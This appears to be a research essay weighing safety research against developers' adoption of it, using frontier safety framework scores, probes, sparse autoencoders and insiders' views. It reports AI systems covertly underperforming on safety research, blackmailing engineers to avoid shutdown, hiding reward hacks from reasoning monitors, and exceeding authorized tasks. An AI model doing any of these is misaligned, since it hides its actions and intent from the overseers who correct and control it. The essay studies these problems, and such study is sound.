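If all four hold, each new safety finding slows down only the developers who act on it. Investors move to the faster companies, whose better models also help them do research, and eventually a reckless developer leads. According to the post, if policy is weak, weak safety research would be less dangerous than strong research because it would let cautious developers stay close enough to compete. The best outcome combines strong research with enforced rules. The post recommends spending more on advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research, but with money redirected from research if necessary.

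A simple calculation shows when safety research would backfire. Suppose only the leading developer matters, a cautious leader carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a reckless one 30%, and each is equally likely to lead. The total risk is 20%. Now suppose a new technique halves the cautious developer's risk to 5% but slows it down. Total risk still falls as long as the cautious developer's chance of leading stays above 40%. If the reckless developer also adopts some of the technique, and its risk falls to 27%, that threshold falls to about 32%. So safety research could backfire, but only through techniques that substantially reduce a cautious developer's chance of leading.

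The third premise is nearly true by definition. The fourth is plausible, but in the laboratory groups, players who began with high effort usually reduced it to match the lowest. If cautious developers did the same, the research would be wasted, but no one would gain the lead as a result.

The first two premises are harder to reconcile with the post's observation that the top developers have similar capabilities despite large differences in safety. If caution set developers back a lot and being ahead helped them get further ahead, we might expect a clear gap in capabilities by now. The post says we shouldn't count on the similarity lasting. That could well be right as AI does more of the work of improving AI, but it is a forecast.

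The post calls the second premise perhaps the weakest, and how true it is depends on the technique. A developer is unlikely to lose its lead by adopting something as cheap to run as Google DeepMind's misuse probes, but it might by adding several months of testing before each release. To show how caution can hurt a developer, the post cites the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which stops federal contractors from using its products. But the post links the designation to a dispute with the Defense Department, so it is little evidence of how much adopting a research finding would hurt a developer.

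The best reply is that safety research can also help cautious developers keep up with reckless rivals. They already spend time and computing power on tests, so a quicker test that works equally well would slow them down less. The post accepts that this could happen, but suggests that investors might avoid cautious developers anyway.

The post also doesn't consider what happens when policy is strong but research is weak. Regulators can't usefully require a test that nobody has invented, and good tests may take years to develop. If funders cut research now to pay for advocacy, they might win a law with little to enforce. The argument is therefore better as a warning about particular projects than as a case against safety research in general. It is strongest against a technique that would delay releases by months and that only the most careful developer would use.

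## What frontier developers have put into practice, and where projects failed

Twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will look for catastrophic risks in their models and what they will do if they find them. SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and that the median was 18%.

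Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. The best company scored 20 points below this ceiling, and the ceiling is 46 points below a perfect score. Other versions of the ratings differ a little. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's website as giving 35% for the best company and 53% for the ceiling, and a ceiling of 59% has also circulated. With 35% and 59%, the gaps are 24 and 41 points.

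### Two kinds of missing points

The 20 points between Anthropic and the ceiling stand for practices that at least one other company has committed to, so a company that lacks them could adopt them without having to invent them. The 46 points above the ceiling stand for practices that SaferAI would expect in a mature high-risk industry but that no AI company has fully committed to. Some of these may not exist yet in a form that suits AI.

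If each company copied its peers, Anthropic's score would rise by a factor of 1.6 and the median company's would triple. The balance between the two kinds of missing points varies a lot by area.

| Area of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling | Points the median company could gain by copying | Points above the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% | 55 | 25 |
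| Treatment: safeguards and security | 21% | 54% | 33 | 46 |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% | 31 | 53 |
| Analysis and evaluation: measuring risk and deciding how much is acceptable | 17% | 39% | 22 | 61 |

Stelling and colleagues suggest that weak governance may come from developers not adopting practices that already exist, such as the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and nuclear plants have long had. Risk analysis may instead need new methods, because good ways to measure the risk from a frontier model may not exist.

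Companies could earn some of the points above the ceiling with existing methods, though. No company scored above 10% for commitments to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Researchers have published methods for doing this, and an early version of OpenAI's framework set up a workstream for it, but companies have either not adopted these practices or have dropped them.

The score most relevant to alignment research is for measures against loss of control, or AI systems acting outside human oversight. The median was 6%, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Companies mostly described research they were doing or planned to do. A developer can't adopt a safeguard that nobody has made work, so this area seems to lack research findings as well as adoption. Citing the 54% ceiling as proof that companies already know what to do means relying mainly on governance and security measures.

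These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Google DeepMind, which scored 20%, objected that SaferAI's ratings leave out some of its safety work, Semafor reported. xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results).

The ceiling may also be too high. Companies outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because a strict promise is easier to make when a company's models aren't powerful enough to trigger it. SaferAI helped G42, the company in third place, write its framework.

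### An outside idea that spread and then weakened

Frontier safety frameworks are one idea that developers have adopted. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to write a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one. Stelling and colleagues name six that made the commitment and hadn't kept it.

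Adoption was fast for an idea from a small outside organization, and reached a much higher rate than the 27% for nudges in US cities. All twelve policies included safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, which is probably the most expensive thing a developer could promise.

Four of those eight, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have since weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported their findings in July 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation. The others explained their changes less. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several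 places, and that Google DeepMind had added a provision letting it justify a release by comparing the extra risk with the risk competitors' models already pose. A company that follows such a rule behaves like a player in the minimum-effort game who reduces effort once others have reduced theirs.

So developers tried frontier safety policies (the third link) but kept only the less burdensome parts (the fourth). Some of the changes may have innocent explanations, since a company may learn that an early commitment made little sense. The law may also affect what companies promise, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

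Developers' practices can also improve while their commitments weaken. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, which was only a C+.

### Who does the research

A company can more easily adopt a technique that its own staff developed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six US universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities produced about two-thirds of the papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

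Citations suggest that much of the most influential safety research already comes from organizations that could adopt it themselves, though they reflect what other researchers read, not what engineers use. The drawback is that companies choose the topics. Only 4% of their papers dealt with risks that arise once people are using a product, such as persuasion, misinformation or bad medical advice. Universities did little better, at 6%, and Strauss and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't see the data they would need.

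Outsiders rarely need a frontier model to make a discovery. In a collection of 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, 477 gave enough detail for a language model to score how much the main result depended on frontier AI. Only 13, or 2.7%, reported a main result that researchers couldn't have established without a frontier model. For another 33%, stronger models helped but weren't essential. The remaining 64% needed only weaker models or none. The language model will have misjudged some of these, but the conclusion would hold even if the true share were several times higher than 2.7%.

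For the deception detector, this is good news about the first link but little evidence about the second, which is whether the detector carries over to frontier models. If most findings come from weaker models, many reach a developer before anyone has tested whether they carry over, and the developer's staff have to find time to test them. The need for frontier models was greatest in research on controlling and monitoring AI, at 8.9%. This makes sense because it is hard to test a safeguard on a model too weak to get around it.

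Companies were involved in 36% of the contributions with known affiliations, but 52% of the most cited ones, which agrees with what Strauss and colleagues found.

### What outsiders can't see

Nobody outside the companies has a list of the safety techniques that developers considered and rejected, so a count of known cases can be badly distorted. Suppose a developer tries 20 techniques, keeps four, and publishes something about those four and two of the 16 it dropped. An outsider sees six cases and concludes that developers adopt two-thirds of what they try, when the true figure is a fifth. Techniques that the company never got around to trying leave no record at all.

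Technical failures are also easier to see than bad company decisions. Researchers can report that a method performed badly in an experiment without embarrassing their employer, but a manager who rejects a good method because it would slow down a product has no reason to announce it. The public usually learns of such decisions only when somebody resigns or talks to a reporter. The known cases therefore probably overstate how weak the technical links are compared with the company's decisions.

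Companies may also do safety work that they don't disclose. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google released a leading model without the public documentation it had promised to governments. Google said it had tested the model before release, which may well be true. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. A company that kept a promise privately would have lost points, so the average measures what outsiders can verify better than it measures what companies do.

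The cases below can show how particular links hold or fail, but not how often.

### Failures before anyone had something to adopt

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

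The missing link here was resources, which come before the first link in the detector example. The team hadn't had the means to produce the findings it was set up to look for, so OpenAI hadn't rejected any. The promise also set no schedule. OpenAI could have held back most of the computing power for later years, so providing a small share in the first ten months didn't strictly break the promise. A funder who relies on a company's contribution to a project should probably ask for specific amounts and dates.

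AI models now do some of the research, which adds another way for it to fail. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they described it as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

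OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but it didn't find the exact cause. It thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. If the model had refused openly, the researchers would at least have known that the work wasn't getting done.

Wrong conclusions may do more damage than the lost work. If a team asks such a model to build and test a new deception detector and the detector does badly, the team may conclude that the idea was wrong when the model had done the work poorly. The idea then never reaches a developer, and the research record contains a false finding. The O-ring argument for shifting human effort towards adoption assumed that AI does the research well, and OpenAI's result is a reason to check that assumption.

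### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hoped each item would correspond to a concept a person could recognize, so they could read off what a model was representing. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had put a lot of effort into SAEs, reported on whether they helped with the practical task of spotting harmful requests.

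Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open model. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing, some of which disguised a harmful request with tricks that hadn't appeared in training. A linear probe, the simplest kind of classifier, was nearly perfect even on the test prompts. A classifier that used a single item from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) couldn't fit even the training data. One that used about 20 items fit the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

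The team moved most of its effort elsewhere. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a separate comparison that shared two of the team's researchers, similarly found that SAEs looked promising for several jobs but that simpler methods did about as well.

The link that failed was the claim that SAEs would be better than existing tools at something a developer needs. Google DeepMind had good reason to want SAEs to work, since it had paid for the research and employed the people who could have put them into production. More money for persuading companies to adopt them would have been wasted. But a funder who knew only that developers weren't using SAEs to monitor requests could easily have concluded that adoption was the weak link.

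SAEs had helped the team find flaws in its own data, and the team thought they might still be good for exploring strange behavior in models. The researchers were also surprised by how well the linear probes did, and thought developers could use them for monitoring that takes little compute. By January 2026, Google had probes in production, and four of the people who had tested the SAEs were among those who described the work.

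### Methods that reached production

Linear probes came from outside the frontier developers. Kramár and colleagues credit them to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them in 2016 at the University of Montreal. For most of the ten years between their paper and Gemini's probes, there was no widely used chatbot to protect, so the gap isn't a measure of the companies' reluctance.

Besides the original idea, outside researchers contributed part of Google's preferred design, the attention probe, which learns which words in a text deserve the most weight. Kramár and colleagues trace it to Kantamneni and colleagues, who needed a good simple method to compare with SAEs. Two of the five people behind that comparison, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda, also worked on Google's production probes. Google's staff still had to do a great deal to make the method work on real traffic. This suggests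 that an outside project may do best when someone who understands it ends up inside the company, though we can't tell from one case how much that matters.

Probes add little to computing costs, which probably helped. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a safeguard that adds more, a set of classifiers that block attempts to get dangerous help from Claude. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38%, and Anthropic went on to build a new version. A developer willing to spend at most 10% more on computing for safety would have had to reject the first version, however well it worked, but could have run a probe.

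Developers can act on their own findings too. Researchers at Anthropic found that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic says it has significantly updated Claude's safety training since then. The researchers worked for the company that trains Claude, so no outside team had to persuade it to act.

Outsiders seem to have influenced how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. In October 2026, METR reported that an outside review had found gaps in that monitoring. OpenAI said the same month that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that the review helped, though OpenAI might have planned the change anyway.

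If so, adoption succeeded under the conditions we would expect from the record of US cities. OpenAI already had a monitoring system and people to run it, so the reviewers were asking it to improve something it already had, much like asking a city to revise a letter it already sends. The comparison is loose, because finding a gap in a company's defenses probably puts more pressure on its managers than a trial of a reminder letter puts on city officials.

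### Fidelity when something goes wrong by accident

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch bad behavior. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If training penalizes a model for mentioning something it shouldn't do, the model may stop mentioning it and keep doing it. Google's policy is therefore not to penalize its models for what they write in their reasoning.

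Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that broke this rule by accident. A penalty meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

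- Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

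If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end. The hacks the model mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have reported a 10% drop in hacking when the total had risen by 26%.

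A monitor that reads the reasoning could catch at most 88.8% of hacks at the start of the run and 63.6% at the end, so the mistake reduced this fidelity link to about 72% of its initial value. The practical damage was limited because the run was small and no production model came from it. But Google had understood the method, adopted it and made a rule to protect it, and the method still failed in that run because of an error in the training setup. Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning more than once.

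An outside researcher could do little about this kind of failure. Google already believed that reading a model's reasoning works, so better evidence for it wouldn't have helped. An automatic check that stops a training run when a penalty is applied to the reasoning might have helped. A grant could pay for developing such a check, but only the company training the model could install it.

Developers can also choose to accept lower fidelity. Kramár and colleagues set the alarm threshold for their probes to minimize a weighted mix of errors, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. This is sensible for a product, because requests for help defending a computer system look a lot like requests for help attacking one, but it means that some attacks the probes could have caught will get through. The probes they studied check only what users type, not what the model answers, so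 developers would need another way to catch an attack that looks innocent until the model replies.

Reviews of whole companies report similar problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. This is a judgment by outsiders with limited access, whereas the Google case came from the company's own report, and outsiders probably could not have discovered it.

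### A test that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal said it had been more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

This is one of the clearest public cases of safety tests changing what a frontier developer released. The tests had to detect a problem in the newest model, and someone with authority had to accept a delay. OpenAI had a procedure for that decision. Stelling and colleagues had given its framework 75% for its rules on when a model may go ahead and 90% for its safety advisory committee, although the framework also lets the company's leaders decide without the committee. Rules on when a model may go ahead were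 the strongest part of decision-making across the industry, with nine of the twelve companies scoring at least 50%. Many developers may therefore already have a place to use a better alignment test, but they often won't have one for a new kind of safeguard.

It is harder to say whether the decision prevented harm, since nobody knows what the model would have done in public. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If its engineers found out why GPT-6.1 behaved badly and fixed the cause, the tests probably made the public safer. If they adjusted the training until the bad results went away, the new model may only have become better at passing those tests. To tell which happened, researchers would need something like the deception detector to work on a frontier model.

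## Whether adoption is the limiting link: the judgement of people in the field

People who have worked at or closely with frontier developers disagree about which link is limiting. Some think developers already have plenty of useful techniques but won't make the sacrifices needed to use them. Others think nobody has a technique that would make the strongest models safe.

### Pressure against inconvenience

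Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which develops safeguards against AI models that may be working against their developers. In an early model of adoption, he proposed that a company uses a reliable alignment technique if the pressure to use it outweighs the inconvenience. The pressure can come from the company's leaders, its employees or others. Ordinary companies spend money on animal welfare and the environment for similar reasons.

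A technique can be inconvenient for many reasons besides computing costs. It might need unfamiliar software, a more complicated process, or skills the company doesn't have. Shlegeris had the impression that machine learning researchers underuse methods that involve human labelers simply because dealing with labelers is annoying. A company might also find it inconvenient to keep an independent team that attacks its models and to take that team's findings seriously.

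On this model, a company can pass up a good technique because it doesn't care, because it cares a little but the technique is too much trouble, or because the technique would make its models uncompetitive. Shlegeris would have been surprised at the time if a company had passed one up because it didn't care. He thought a determined effort could persuade basically any existing developer to do fairly easy things. He saw much of the point of applied alignment research as preventing cases where a company cares a little but finds the technique too much trouble.

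Even if adoption is the weak link, research may be the best way to strengthen it. Suppose the deception detector has an inconvenience of 10 on some scale, and the developer will adopt it only if the pressure to do so exceeds that. If a funder thinks the pressure is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12.5, the chance of adoption is 20%. Researchers could double the chance to 40% by making the detector easier to run, cutting its inconvenience to 7.5. Campaigners could have the same effect by adding 2.5 units of pressure. But if the pressure is certain to be below 5, neither change would lead to adoption.

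### Ten people on the inside

By January 2025 Shlegeris was planning for much less pressure. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) describes an AI company where only ten employees are really concerned about catastrophe from misaligned AI, and their colleagues only say they are. The ten can do more or less what they like as long as it is easier for the company to put up with them than to fire them.

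Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap and very easy for other staff to follow. If a measure makes someone else's work harder, the company will roll it back. The team can still build something complicated if no one outside the team has to deal with the complexity. A deception detector that scans stored records of the company's own AI use might be acceptable, but one that requires another team to rewrite its training code would not.

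Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if outside researchers designed techniques for them to import. He found the scenario "scarily plausible", either because the leading company might be careless or because at least one of several equally advanced companies probably would be.

Commenters with experience of AI companies thought even this was too hopeful. Rohin Shah (rohinmshah), who works at Google DeepMind, replied that almost every useful measure makes someone's work harder, because production systems are complicated and a safety team has to bother other people just to get the information it needs. Another commenter explained that most systems at such companies barely work, so anyone who wants to change one needs to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

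They also disagreed about how much of the company's computing power the ten would have. Shlegeris sometimes imagined 3%. Shah guessed about 0.3%, because the team would be about 1% of the staff, its work wouldn't need much computing, and the company would value that work less than its other research. Shah thought a team could still do useful safety work with that much, but he doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much. Someone replying to him agreed that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill.

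Shah allowed one likely exception, monitoring the company's internal AI use after the fact. This would inconvenience some people, but probably not many, and the team could combine it with analysis the company wanted anyway. Another commenter suggested measures that improve the product, such as catching jailbreaks. Google's misuse probes are arguably another example.

One reply to Shah was that Google's systems are more complicated than most, so a smaller company might be easier to change. That seems fair, but Shah's objection also applies to new safeguards at any frontier developer. The researchers who invent safety methods usually aren't the engineers who put them into production. Those engineers have to make the model safer without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right, and outsiders can't easily study these trade-offs.

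If Shah is right, adoption is an even weaker link than *Ten people on the inside* suggests, and designing techniques that need few resources would solve less of the problem, because someone in the company has to want each measure enough to put up with some disruption.

### Buying safety with a limited budget

Whereas the pressure model covers one technique at a time, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Shlegeris, 2026) covers all of a developer's safety measures together. In this model, the developer has a safety budget, which is the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. People who want more safety can either improve the techniques, so that the same loss of usefulness reduces risk more, or increase the budget. At the extreme, a larger budget might mean not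 training or releasing a model at all.

For illustration, suppose a developer can choose among three measures whose effects simply add up:

| Measure | Usefulness lost | Risk removed | Risk removed per 1% of usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes on all traffic | 1% | 8 points | 8 |
| A second model that reviews what AI agents do | 3% | 12 points | 4 |
| Longer tests before release | 4% | 8 points | 2 |

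With a budget of 4%, the developer buys the first two measures and removes 20 points of risk. Doubling the budget to 8%, or halving the cost of every measure, lets it buy all three and remove 28 points.

A new technique also has to compete with what the developer already does. A developer whose budget is fully spent will adopt the technique only by dropping something less efficient, so the gain is smaller than the technique's effect on its own. A funder who looked only at how well the technique worked would overestimate the grant's impact.

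The model works best when the developer agrees with the person pushing for safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It can also work when the developer cares less, if the people pressing for safety choose which safety measures it takes. For example, employees who threaten to quit can ask for the measures they think reduce risk most for their cost, and can check that the company complies. Many employees do want a change, and more than 1,300 at frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

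The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. The developer then tries to satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Suppose a regulator prefers longer tests because inspectors can easily check that they took place. The developer spends its 4% on those tests and removes 8 points of risk, when the same sacrifice could have removed 20. Poorly informed employees can cause the same problem, as can outside risk assessors who need to convince a particular audience.

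In such cases Shlegeris recommends judging a proposal by its political feasibility as well as its cost. A company might accept an expensive measure that is easy to explain and verify, and refuse a cheaper one that no important group has asked for. He also recommends that researchers favor techniques that still work when a company applies them without real commitment. This is one reason he likes AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. Outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model has good intentions.

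Shlegeris has therefore become more pessimistic about what companies will do unprompted and more interested in changing their behavior. He still thinks a few people could prevent a good deal of harm by implementing techniques that require few resources. But he is less keen on that approach than he was in January 2025 and relatively more in favor of pushing companies to make bigger sacrifices. There are signs that companies sometimes will. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

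### The case for political will

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' safety practices, has made the same diagnosis of Google DeepMind. He liked the extended abstract of its paper on dealing with misuse and misalignment, including the emphasis on measures the company could put in place quickly. But he thought safety there depended more on whether leaders would accept moderately costly measures than on whether the safety team had good plans. He later added that he thought the same of Anthropic.

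This is an informed outsider's impression, and he gave no examples of good plans that leaders had turned down. It also concerns only the next improvement, not everything safety requires. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders show that its researchers can lack good techniques in a particular area even when the company is willing to use them.

*The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the AI safety think tank CeSIA, argues more broadly that good practices already exist but companies under competitive pressure don't adopt them, so governments will have to enforce them. It says governments aren't doing so because most of the people who shape AI policy have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The essay concludes that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.

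The essay cites SaferAI's low scores for developers' safety frameworks as evidence that practices exist but go unused. It also cites the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this screening for years, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, but it still isn't mandatory.

The essay also quotes Shlegeris as saying that the field knows about 40 measures that don't seem that hard and would probably remove much of the problem. He used to think companies would do the easy things if people pushed, but he says he has drastically lowered his estimate of how many of these measures AI companies have the time or appetite for. One commenter vaguely remembered that Shlegeris had since limited the claim to AI of roughly human ability, which would make it a much weaker argument about superintelligence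 (AI far more capable than people).

Some of the essay's evidence supports a different conclusion. It cites Anthropic's accidental training against its models' written reasoning as an example of companies failing to apply a practice. But Anthropic was trying to follow the practice and made mistakes in carrying it out, so stronger political will might have done little to prevent the failure. The essay also reports that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and suggests that there should be at least as many advocates as researchers. Those researchers study policy, so the ratio may be a good reason to write fewer policy papers, but it isn't evidence about the value of technical work such as another deception detector.

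Advocacy also has a theory of impact, in which a conversation has to change an official's mind, the official has to get a rule passed, someone has to enforce it, and the company has to comply in a way that reduces risk. The essay acknowledges that the first link can be very weak. It cites research in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. A single meeting with a minister's adviser is likely to achieve almost nothing, according to the essay, so it recommends repeating the message many times through many people. That could work, but the essay doesn't compare the cost with that of a research project. It also discloses a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does this kind of advocacy.

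### What Greenblatt's estimates imply

The best quantitative support for *Ten people on the inside* comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who worked out many of its ideas with Shlegeris. He estimated the risk of an AI takeover under different levels of effort to prevent it. In Plan D, about ten people in each company try to implement safety measures. In Plan A, governments reach and enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. He first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, and has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%.

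| | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Share of Plan D's risk that Plan A removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First estimate | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| Revised estimate | 45% | 19% | 58% |

The revision matters more for the choice between political will and techniques than for the case for Plan A. In the original estimates, about a sixth of the risk remained after governments had done nearly everything advocates could ask, compared with about two-fifths in the revised ones. Greenblatt thinks a nearly ideal version of Plan A would roughly halve the remaining risk, so a good part of that risk depends on how well people carry out the plan.

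The 26 points that Plan A removes reflect more than the value of getting developers to adopt existing techniques, because a slowdown also gives researchers time to find new ones. The figures are one person's guesses about events with no precedent, and the size of the revision suggests how uncertain they are. Still, on both sets of figures, political will helps a great deal but isn't enough.

### Surveys of the field

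*The bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a survey that gives its view some support, taken before the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. The summit brings together leaders and prominent thinkers in work on catastrophic risk, and 58 of them picked up to three areas, from a list of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US ranked highest. Technical AI safety research came tenth, with 15%.

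The question is close to "which link is limiting?" because it is about where extra resources should go. But someone might pick advocacy because few people fund it, even while believing that technical research matters more overall. Only corporate advocacy directly targets developers' decisions. In memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talented people was holding the field back more than a lack of money, but disagreed about how well alignment was going.

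The respondents were also a selected group. One commenter thought the invitations favored a particular set of views and guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and catastrophic risk. Widely read memos had recommended some of the priorities that respondents chose, although an organizer replied that many respondents had probably formed their views earlier or answered before reading the memos.

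An older set of interviews had a different emphasis. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 to imagine a world that had avoided a catastrophe and say what might have prevented it. They talked most about technical solutions, spreading a safety mindset among AI researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. Some thought the field had been wrong to ignore policy. The difference might reflect a change of opinion over two years, but McLean asked different people a different question, so the two results can't establish a trend.

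### The case that nobody knows how

The opposing view is that developers couldn't make their strongest models safe even if they were willing to. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said unreleased models at both companies were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers hadn't found a technical way to control the most advanced models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

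Mills describes two technical obstacles. More capable models are better at reward hacking, including by getting around their safety restrictions. The most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors that read it. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would trick them, and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

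Researchers have made similar points under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can nudge them towards better behavior (Nolan).

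Critics say AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful and to invite favorable regulation. That may explain some executives' statements, but it doesn't explain well why staff would tell the public that their own employer has no plan. A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check the internal tests Mills describes, and "difficult, if not impossible" could mean anything from a problem that takes a lot of resources to solve to a hopeless one.

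The same people also give reasons to think adoption is the limiting link. Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted these statements, said the company's staff understood the risks but were in a race to get there first. Several of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

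A lack of techniques doesn't by itself make research the limiting link, because a developer can always choose not to build a model it can't control. That requires no new findings, but it uses up far more of the safety budget than any detector. Research is the best hope if stopping is politically impossible, but if research would take decades, the best hope is persuading companies and governments to stop or slow down. The insiders who want training to end and those who want more alignment research can agree completely about the techniques and disagree only about whether stopping or research is more realistic.

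### Different risks and different generations of models

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, nevertheless describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly reports that alignment has improved as models have become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

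So adoption could easily be the limiting link for one generation of models and techniques for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety measure has these chances:

| | Today's models | Much stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- |
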